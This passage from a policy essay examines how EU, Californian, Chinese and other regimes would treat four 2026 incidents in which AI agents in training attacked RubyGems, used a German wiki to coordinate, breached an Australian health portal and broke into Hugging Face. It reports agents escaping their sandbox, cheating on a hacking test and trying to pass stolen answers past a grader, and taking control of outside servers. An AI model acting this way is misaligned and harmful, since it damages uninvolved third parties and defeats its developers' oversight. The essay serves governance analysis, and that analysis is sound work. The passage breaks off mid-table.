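Few outsiders could have run this test, for which the developers let the institute switch off filters that block hacking. The institute's staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the institute also helped create the incident by allowing open internet access and configuring some tasks so that the agents believed they couldn't solve them as intended. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, and the behaviour had begun three days before the alert.

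AISI has since reported, in a summary on its website, that GPT-6 Astra attacks software projects without permission more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. The Straits Times reported that in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around one of the institute's test environments. An agency that looked for hidden behaviour only in a rival's models would have missed most of these cases.

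The example is an argument for security bodies like the British one, which belongs to the government's technology department, depends on companies' cooperation and published its own mistakes. It is a weaker argument for an intelligence agency with a classified benchmark. NSA analysts might notice an agent attacking a stranger's project, but Trump's order doesn't require them to look for such attacks or to tell anyone outside government.

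### The six test risks under security policy

Security policy is most thorough on the risk that AI will help someone carry out a major cyberattack. It covers weapons less evenly, since the American and British institutes test whether models can help with them but the June order doesn't mention them. Theft of a model also gets close attention when the suspect is foreign, and the distillation dispute extends that concern to copying a model by training another on its answers. But the order doesn't require any company to protect its model weights.

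Harmful or false output matters to security agencies mainly as propaganda or crime. Injury to a user hardly appears at all.

Agencies differ in whether they cover a model that deceives its developer. The UK institute studies such behaviour, while the American order does not address it. Loss of control of an unreleased model is also covered unevenly. Government testers may catch the danger early, but only if the developer gives them access to the model before its release. Neither the order nor the UK institute's arrangements require a company to report that it has lost control of a model in its own offices.

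## The same incidents under each regime

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing flooded a software library, took over a German wiki, entered an Australian government health portal and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not asked them to do any of this. California and the EU both had reporting duties in force at the time, so these incidents are a fair test of what those duties cover.

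The four events aren't a random sample. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 such incidents. These four became well known because they affected somebody outside the company or because outsiders went looking.

### What happened and who noticed

RubyGems is a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. On 11 and 12 May, automated accounts uploaded more than 2,000 packages to it, some of them malicious. Its security team called this a "major malicious attack" and stopped new sign-ups for four days. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reported at the time that some of the code tried to steal data from the library's own staff. The motive was unclear, because many packages only collected public information from British local councils' websites.

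Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, traced the flood of packages to agents inside OpenAI. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, was more convinced by their resemblance to the work of the wiki agents, which OpenAI had already confirmed were its own. The agents had also tried to steal users' access keys, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the attempt had succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reported OpenAI's reply that the tasks were benign. The tasks may have been benign, but RubyGems still had to close for four days, and by Willison's account OpenAI hadn't told it who was responsible. Kitts and colleagues had only the public packages to work from,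 so it is unclear whether the agents ran on a released model.

OpenAI agents left messages for one another on DseWiki, a dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, gave an early count of more than 15,000 edits in May and June, and Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) later put the total at about 18,000 messages. Outside researchers found the messages in late August. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it misalignment, but its leaders had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether it had put the models involved on the market.

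On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files as well as public ones. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) described the agent's task as health research. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) suggested that the breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation records. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency concerned.

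That was 84 days after the breach, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) noted, drawing on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's statement. The agency read the email the next day, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency) on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response. OpenAI accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, but Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) attributed some of the delay to the Australian government.

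OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes the Hugging Face breach the best documented of the four. OpenAI had given several models a very hard hacking test with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck left their test environment, shared what they found and looked for the answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system.

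Hugging Face's own staff caught the intruders. They reported the break-in to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's first security alert about the break-in came three days later, and on 21 July it announced that its models were responsible. A team at OpenAI had noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious it was.

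Agents running an internal research model carried out most of the break-in. In a July statement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had never intended to release this model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released, played a smaller part that included copying some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset.

### The European definition

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes. The European Commission's guidance extends the reporting duty for the most powerful models to serious cybersecurity breaches. The table applies all five criteria to Hugging Face.

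| Outcome | Did it happen at Hugging Face? |
|---|---|
| Someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Almost certainly not, since Hugging Face contained the intrusion and a platform for sharing models probably isn't critical infrastructure |
| A breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights | Possibly, if the private data included personal data covered by EU law |
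| Serious harm to property or the environment | Only if "property" includes data and computer systems |
| A serious cybersecurity breach (the Commission's addition) | Yes |

The Act doesn't define "property". If the word covers only physical things, this outcome doesn't apply, because the agents broke no hardware. The EU's liability directive gives some support to that reading. It lists damage to property and destruction of data as separate kinds of loss, which suggests that "property" alone might not cover data. Even on a wider reading, the harm would have to be serious, and Hugging Face lost control of some servers and secrets for a few days.

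The Commission's addition is therefore the strongest ground for requiring a report. The agents took over part of OpenAI's research computing as well as Hugging Face's servers, so both the developer and an outside company suffered a breach. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But the addition is guidance, so a company could argue that the list in the Act is complete and that officials can't lengthen it.

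A bigger obstacle, as The Next Web pointed out, is that the reporting duty begins only once a model is on the market, and the main model never was. A lawyer for the Commission could reply that GPT-5.6 Sol took part too. Assuming it was on sale in the EU by July, OpenAI would have had to report at least what the agents running on it did. OpenAI might answer that it was testing a version with reduced safeguards, which no customer could buy. I think that answer is weak, because removing a filter doesn't make it a different model, but no court has ruled on it.

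So the break-in that did the most damage may have required only a partial report. OpenAI did file a report with the Commission about the German wiki, where nothing was stolen. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported on 7 September that the Commission had received it. The Commission wouldn't say which duty OpenAI had filed it under or when OpenAI had sent it, although the Act requires companies to report "without undue delay". OpenAI may have filed out of caution. If so, that suggests a vague duty backed by large fines can bring in reports that a strict reading wouldn't require.

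### Four categories in three states

California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". An event has to fit one of these categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
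3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three categories don't apply. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but this definition counts loss of control, like the theft of weights, only if someone is injured.

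*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) analyzed the fourth category a few days after the breach and found every step uncertain. OpenAI's later account resolves some of that uncertainty.

A model counts as a **frontier model** only if it took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI described the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its August post didn't give the training compute for either. If both were below the threshold, neither is a frontier model and the analysis ends here.

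**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might just have used every available means of solving their tasks, and they had no evidence on whether the agents hid anything. OpenAI has since reported that many agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but expected the grader to check whether they had found them in the intended way. They kept attacking Hugging Face partly to get past that check. Trying to pass off a stolen answer as legitimate work looks a lot like deception. However, the agents wrote down their reasoning fairly openly, and OpenAI found that its monitoring tools would have flagged much of it.

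**Getting around controls or monitoring.** The agents got around controls, since OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But the definition seems to require that they do this by means of deception, and a strict reader could object that they did it by exploiting software flaws and that the deception was about their test scores.

The incident probably meets the condition that the behaviour occur outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking against assigned targets, not to see whether agents would attack an uninvolved company.

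**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element, because an intrusion with limited financial damage is far less severe than mass death. The case has become somewhat stronger since they wrote, because OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The company would find it awkward to say this publicly and then tell California that the risk hadn't materially increased.

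Overall, the law arguably required a report, but not clearly. Pho reported that Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, called its failure to cover the hack a mistake. Arnold and Llerena also noted that the test is backwards, because a company has to work out whether its model was deceptive and how dangerous it is before it knows whether to report, yet reports are meant to help officials work that out. Even if a report were required, the company would have to provide little more than a date and a short summary.

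A clearer duty to report might not have made the Hugging Face breach public any sooner. California allows 15 days, and OpenAI went public two days after its own alert. The deadline would have mattered more in the Australian case, where OpenAI found the breach almost four weeks before sending the email. But that case is far from meeting the definition, since nobody was injured and there is no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI.

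### What other regulators would have seen

If the developer and all the affected sites had been Chinese, the developer would have had no duty to report any of the four incidents, because the content rules exempt developers that offer nothing to the public. Only the wiki might still have attracted an inspector's attention, because it had thousands of unlabelled machine-written posts on a public website. The inspector would probably have asked who should have labelled them and whether any were illegal. It would have seemed a mere curiosity that agents working on separate tasks were using the posts to coordinate.

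Under product liability, it is hard to identify a product and a victim. The EU's directive compensates individuals, so Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't claim. RubyGems lost four days of sign-ups and a lot of staff time, which don't count as injury, damaged property or lost personal data. An Australian whose records an agent had read would have a privacy complaint rather than a product claim. Any of the organisations could still try to sue OpenAI for negligence. Hugging Face seems unlikely to, since its chief executive said there had been no malicious intent and the two companies investigated the incident together.

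Consumer-protection law got further, because a state attorney general can investigate without an injured customer. California's attorney general announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). That power has limits too. According to the state's complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI answered with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

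A security agency would have learned of two of the events because victims ordinarily report break-ins. Services Australia told the signals directorate, and Hugging Face told law enforcement. In both cases the agency would have opened a file on an intrusion, but it would have needed OpenAI to tell it that the intruder was an AI system acting against its developer's wishes.

Government testers had already seen part of the danger. OpenAI's July statement cited the UK AI Security Institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, complicated cyber operations. The surprise was the propensity to use that capability against an uninvolved third party. This propensity also depended heavily on the setup. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with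 the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. An agency that tested only the version on sale could easily have concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

### The four events side by side

The table rates an event "reportable" if the regime gives an authority a clear route to learn of it as it happened, "arguable" if the route is uncertain or lawyers could reasonably disagree, and "invisible" if there is no real route. Liability law imposes no duty to report, so its ratings depend on whether anyone could bring a claim strong enough to force disclosure. The Chinese row assumes a Chinese developer and Chinese sites.

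| Regime | RubyGems, May | German wiki, May and June | Australian portal, June | Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on models | Arguable: a cybersecurity breach, but perhaps by a model never marketed | Arguable: no clear harm, though OpenAI filed a report | Arguable: a breach outside the EU, perhaps by a model never marketed | Reportable for GPT-5.6 Sol's part, if the Commission's guidance holds; arguable for the main model |
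| California's SB 53 | Invisible: no injury, and any deception was aimed at RubyGems | Arguable, but weak: agents found their own way to communicate, with little sign of catastrophic risk | Invisible: no injury and no known deception of OpenAI | Arguable: turns on deception and catastrophic risk |
| China's content rules | Invisible: no service offered to the public | Arguable: unlabelled machine-written posts on a public site | Invisible: nothing published | Invisible: a break-in, with no service offered to the public |
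| Product liability | Invisible: lost time, but no injury or damaged property | Invisible: no measurable harm | Invisible: a privacy matter at most | Invisible: the victim is a company and the main model wasn't for sale |
| Security agency | Arguable: an attack with no known culprit | Invisible: anyone may edit the site, so nobody would report a break-in | Reportable by the victim, which did report it | Reportable by the victim, which did report it |

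California's law and the EU's duties on models were in force before any of these events, so the lack of a law can't explain the doubtful cells in the first two rows. The Commission's power to fine model developers began on 2 August 2026, after all four events, which might be one reason the wiki report arrived when it did. New York's and Illinois's laws weren't yet in force, but because they share California's definition, an exact repeat of the Hugging Face breach would leave their officials with the same argument. The EU's new liability directive also comes too late to cover these events, though an earlier start would have changed little.

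### Frame, drafting or nobody looking

One way to sort the gaps is to ask whether the event would still have fallen outside the law if everyone had known all the facts at the time. If so, the next question is whether changing a phrase would have covered it or whether the whole scheme would have needed a different starting point.

Product liability and China's content rules would have needed a different trigger to cover most of these incidents. Both apply only once something reaches the public, as a service or as a product on sale, and most of these agents had not reached the public in either way. The gap therefore probably comes from treating AI as content or as a product. The EU's requirement that a model be on the market has the same limitation, since it comes from product law.

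SB 53, by contrast, was written with exactly this danger in mind, and it requires large developers to manage the risk that an internal model evades oversight. Deleting the words about death and bodily injury from its third category would have made the Hugging Face breach reportable, provided the model counted as a frontier model. This may not have been careless drafting, since a high bar for reporting may have been one of the concessions needed to get any bill signed after the veto of SB 1047. Either way, the capability frame didn't cause it. The undefined word "property" in the EU's Act is also a drafting gap, as is the missing deadline for cases like the wiki, where a model misbehaves without measurable consequences.

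The remaining gaps are in monitoring, and no definition would have fixed them. Australian officials learned of the breach from an email. OpenAI had good monitoring tools but wasn't running them on the hacking test, and a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, however well the reporting duty is written. OpenAI later found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

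The RubyGems attack is harder to classify. RubyGems' security team saw it almost at once, and so did several security companies, which gave it a name and treated it as a hostile campaign. They couldn't explain why anybody would go to such trouble to collect public documents from British councils. They were looking for a person with a motive, and four months passed before anyone showed publicly that there probably wasn't one.

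## Whether frames change what officials attend to

The Hugging Face break-in may have fallen outside California's reporting duty because of a few words about death and bodily injury. That doesn't explain why legislators chose those words. A gap in a law can come from how its drafters framed the subject, from the institution that wrote or enforces it, or from a judgement that the risk is small. The right fix depends on which of these caused the gap, since a better description of the danger won't give a regulator new powers.

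### Telling the causes apart

The cleanest test of a frame would vary only the description. Suppose a researcher gives 200 officials at one agency the same facts about an AI agent that broke into a stranger's servers. Half read an account that calls the agent a faulty product, and half read one that calls it a dangerous capability. The researcher then asks the officials what they would want from the company. If the first group wants complaint records and the second wants capability tests, the description has changed what they look for.

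To test the institution's effect instead, the researcher would give the same description to two agencies. The researcher should be able to tell officials who judged the risk small from those who overlooked it, because people who have weighed a risk can usually say why they dismissed it.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The frame | Officials in one agency react differently to two descriptions of the same facts | They react in the same way |
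| The institution | Two agencies react differently to one description, or priorities change when the job moves to another agency | An agency takes up a new kind of risk with its old powers |
| A judgement that the risk is small | Documents name the risk and give reasons for leaving it out, and officials change their minds after new evidence | Silence about the risk, or no reaction to new evidence |

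Lobbying can work through any of these, for instance by supplying the description or by steering a bill to a friendly committee.

The 18 American state committee reports are a useful test of the table. None of them mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. If the committees had considered this risk and judged it unlikely, at least one would probably have said so, as a Chinese think tank did about loss of control.

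The committees' assignments explain the silence better. Migineishvili and colleagues found that eleven of the reports aimed for economic growth and ten for better government services. The reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks, and they mentioned no risks in farming. But the assignments can't be the whole explanation, because fifteen reports also aimed for responsible governance, which could cover almost any risk.

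### An experiment on legislators

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, ran a rare experiment on officials. Working with a non-partisan think tank, they emailed about 7,300 state legislative offices and varied the message at random. Some offices got a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only some background on the think tank. The messages also differed in emphasis, with some about economic and international competition and others about ethics.

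*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar. It found that stories raised engagement by 34 percent over a plain control message and expert information by 28 percent, which the researchers treat as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control message, about 134 would have responded to a story. The economic and ethical versions did equally well among both Republicans and Democrats.

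The experiment measured only whether an office took a first look, so the lack of advantage for either description is not strong evidence against framing. Entman's theory is mainly about what people conclude afterwards. One aide might click on the story of the mistaken arrest and start thinking about limits on police software, while another clicks on a story about China and starts thinking about research funding, and the experiment would count each as one click.

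The two emphases correspond loosely to seeing AI as a faulty product and as a source of national power. No office received a message that presented AI as published content or discussed a model escaping its developer's control.

Offices in states that hadn't yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, as were those in better-resourced legislatures. The way AI is described may therefore influence officials most before their state has a law with fixed categories, though a click is weak evidence for that.

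A follow-up survey suggests that broad descriptions hide disagreements. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports answers from 129 legislative offices, about 2 percent of those invited. Asked to choose, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. But 51 percent of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. The offices that answered are probably more interested in AI than those that didn't.

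### Who leads whom on Twitter

Another way to study attention is to see who talks about a subject first. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to sort the tweets into three frames (innovation, ethics and international competition), and a tweet could belong to more than one. He then estimated how much Congress's weekly tweeting rose when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, roughly a typical week-to-week swing.

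| Subject of the tweets | Estimated rise in Congress's tweets | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if none existed. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, Congress followed the public on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. Congress's tweets barely affected the public's, with estimated increases of 1 to 3 percent.

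The result for ethics is weaker than it looks. Congress sent only about two tweets a week on the subject, so the study could easily have missed a real effect, and an estimate of 13 percent isn't far below one of 20. Schiff acknowledges this possibility and cautions that the public and Congress may both have been reacting to the same events. People who used the hashtag #AI in 2018 were also not representative of voters.

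Over the same three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that raised ethics grew from almost nothing to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Someone other than the hashtag's users must have put ethics on the agenda. Advocates, academics and journalists are the obvious candidates, but the data don't show who it was.

More talk about ethics didn't necessarily bring more duties. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) read 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020. Ethics was prominent in statements of purpose, but most concrete proposals concerned research funding, access to data, technical education and military needs. Officials often justified even trustworthy AI as a way to get more consumers to adopt it. One of Schiff's tentative explanations is that agencies interpreted ethical questions through their usual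 norms and tools. If so, officials can adopt a new frame in what they say while their agencies' work stays much the same.

### Do large fears crowd out present harms?

A common objection to talking about catastrophe is that people can worry about only so much. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public debate about risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If attention is limited in this way, a law about loss of control would take attention away from people whom AI is harming now.

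*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential risk, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

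Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms than the control group did.

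One exception came in the second experiment, where the catastrophe headlines lowered people's estimate of how serious present harms would be, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop was of borderline significance, and it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment.

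The crowding-out claim looks wrong for individual concern, at least in the minutes after reading a headline. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) pointed out that it could still be right for institutions, because the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' time. Survey participants can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a regulator that assigns six of its ten investigators to loss of control has four left for fraud, even if its staff care about fraud as much as before.

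Anecdotal evidence suggests that the language of rivalry changes what officials in Washington attend to. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article argues that the race story is crowding out meaningful policy. Institutions that took up a new concern have sometimes dropped an old one and sometimes kept it. Britain's AI institute gave up work on bias when the government turned it towards security, while Chinese officials added loss of control to their guidance and kept their content rules. Budgets and staff lists would be better evidence of officials' priorities than surveys, but the published experiments don't include them.

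### What reached voters in 2026

Public concern can also influence officials through elections. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reported that state legislators respond to their constituents and to national politicians, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. Descriptions of AI that make people want to act could therefore affect what legislators prioritize.

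*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about existential risk came last.

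This method only ranks messages against one another, so a theme could come last even if people cared about it. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one odd message about an AI therapist, which shows how much the results can depend on the three sentences used for each theme. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications groups and wanted to know how to mobilise people, although their finding was inconvenient for campaigners who prefer to talk about extinction. However, people in their focus groups who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

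The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes other survey experiments, on 7,867 American adults. All of the messages were about understanding AI and its biases, and none were about catastrophe.

Polls before the midterm elections suggested that voters were less interested in beating China than their representatives were. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported that a majority of 2,702 registered voters polled in April preferred stricter rules, even when the question warned that the United States might lose its lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, described a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of creative organisations. Both results depend on how the pollsters worded the choice, as did the result of the AIDS survey that Entman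 cited.

Politicians kept talking about the AI arms race, but Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) observed that they used it to justify very different policies. This is a problem for any simple theory of framing, because if both sides of an argument can use the same frame, it can't explain why one side won.

In the midterm campaign, candidates of both parties focused on job losses, utility bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's groups had done badly.

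Jobs and children were also the two themes that did best in the message test. Of the six test risks, only injury to a user was clearly a campaign issue, and utility bills don't fit the content, product or capability frame. A new member of Congress therefore has an obvious electoral reason to regulate companion chatbots, while the case for rules on unreleased models will probably depend more on organised groups and the next incident. Campaign themes mainly show what candidates expected to work, so they are indirect evidence of what voters cared about.

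### Does the institution choose the frame?

On the rival account, officials start with the powers and habits of their institution and describe AI in whatever way fits those powers and habits. A media regulator, for example, describes AI as content because removing content is within its powers. The frame would then be a result of how the institution already works, and changing the vocabulary would achieve little.

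Parliamentary speeches give this account some support. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used a language model to find and classify speeches about AI and work among 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55 percent involved promoting or investing in AI and 22 percent involved regulating or restricting it. Parties mostly fitted AI into positions they already held. Governing parties were also more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, even after controlling for party family, country and year. Being responsible for the economy seems to change how politicians describe the technology, although a seat in government is only a rough stand-in for a regulator's mandate.

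However, institutions don't fully determine frames, because a frame can change while the institution stays the same. Jacobson and colleagues traced one such change in Idaho in 2019, when the legislature was considering a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was free of bias. Opponents in a House committee disputed the problem, and a defence lawyers' representative called it theoretical compared with the unfairness of cash bail.

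The bill's sponsor then changed his argument, saying that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor and that the public should at least be able to see how it worked. The legislature dropped the requirement to prove fairness, kept public access to the documents behind the software, and passed the bill unanimously. As a result, anyone in Idaho can inspect how the software works, but this law doesn't require anyone to show that the software treats groups equally.

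I find this the best evidence that a frame can affect a law's duties, because the legislature and the software stayed the same. But it isn't a clean experiment, because legislators also doubted that anyone could certify software as unbiased. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers whose business the software threatened, also helped to draft and amend the bill, and so helped to choose the new description that got it through. The coalition's director told the committee that transparency was the most important part, whether or not anyone solved the problem of racial bias.

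Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for campaigners' attempts to attach an issue to a different policy area. Unlike venue shopping, it doesn't require a new institution. Colorado's legislature split on party lines over AI in insurance pricing in 2021, when the debate was about racial discrimination. A year later it passed limits on facial recognition with votes from both parties, including some vocal opponents of the insurance bill. But the second bill also covered schools as well as the police and had the support of six academics, so the difference in votes can't be attributed to the frame alone.

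Some regulators have taken an interest in new risks while working within their existing institutions. California's attorney general used a law on unfair business practices to pursue AI agents that had escaped from a test. The US Food and Drug Administration reached pesticides through its authority over food. In China, the internet regulator's experts wrote about models that deceive their evaluators. Each institution let its staff consider a new risk but strongly affected what they could do about it. California's lawyers had to present the escapes as deception and a public nuisance, and the Chinese experts could only give advice.

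Evidence prompted at least two of these changes. California's investigation followed OpenAI's announcement, and the Chinese framework cites behaviour that the industry had already reported. Both changes look more like officials revising their judgement of a risk than adopting a new way of describing it. Opinion among local American officials may have changed for a similar reason. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later. Between the two surveys, Republicans shifted notably towards majority support for regulating AI. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in that period, which gave officials both new facts about AI and new ways of talking about it, so the surveys can't separate the effects of the two.

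None of these studies directly compares the content, product and capability frames, and clicks, tweets and survey answers are weak evidence of how laws are made. The studies make it plausible that how an issue is described can help it get officials' attention and, occasionally, change what a bill requires. They don't show that treating AI as content or as a product caused the gaps in any particular regulatory regime.

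The ideal experiment may never happen, because few officials regulate frontier models and Schiff and Schiff needed thousands of offices for their study. Comparing states could come closer to that ideal. New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident, but only Illinois will require outside audits. Once the audits begin, if Illinois officials learn of dangers that New York officials miss, the frame can't explain the difference.

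## Ways to widen what a regime sees

The easiest way to close a gap in a law is to interpret the existing text more broadly, because that requires no new legislation. Changing a definition does, and hiring people who can use the new information requires funding. How a law treats AI also affects which fixes are practical. A duty to report on unreleased models fits easily into a law that treats AI as a capability, but most content and product laws apply only once something is released.

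### Reading the European duty by its purpose

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), argues for a generous reading of the Act's duty to report serious incidents. LawAI points out that the drafters wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems, and that the later chapter on models borrowed it unchanged. It therefore recommends a purposive reading, which interprets the duty in light of its aim of telling regulators about dangers they can't see for themselves. The EU's top court already considers a provision's aims as well as its wording.

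This reading would settle two doubts about the Hugging Face incident. The Commission's guidance lists a model copying its own weights as an example of a cybersecurity breach, so LawAI infers that the guidance covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. The Act also covers incidents that a model causes indirectly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that once Sol's role brings the incident under the Act, OpenAI must also report the internal model's role.

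OpenAI told the EU about Hugging Face but, according to LawAI, didn't report the RubyGems attack. The company decided for itself how broadly to read the law. Another company could insist on the narrow reading until a court ruled, and judges might hesitate to uphold a large fine for failing to report something the Act doesn't clearly mention.

LawAI would also extend the duty to purely internal models with foreseeable, substantial effects in the EU, though it isn't sure the Act allows this. The extension might cover the German wiki, but probably not the Australian portal. If companies keep reporting incidents only after outsiders find them, the generous reading isn't working.

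### Events that a company can observe

California's definition leaves less room for interpretation because it specifies deaths, injuries and dollar amounts. State officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026), Governor Newsom asked agencies to recommend a definition that included "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

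LawAI proposed one. A developer would have to report each of these events, whether or not it caused harm:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their alteration or theft
- a model getting around its developer's controls
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously
- damage to critical infrastructure, or its disruption

The developer would no longer have to decide whether an event showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk" before it knew whether to report.

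The federal government published a different definition in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) describes a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the limits on their task or human oversight measures. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed. The practices are voluntary, but a legislature could borrow the wording. The table applies all three definitions to the four incidents of 2026.

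| Incident | SB 53 now | LawAI's definition | Federal definition |
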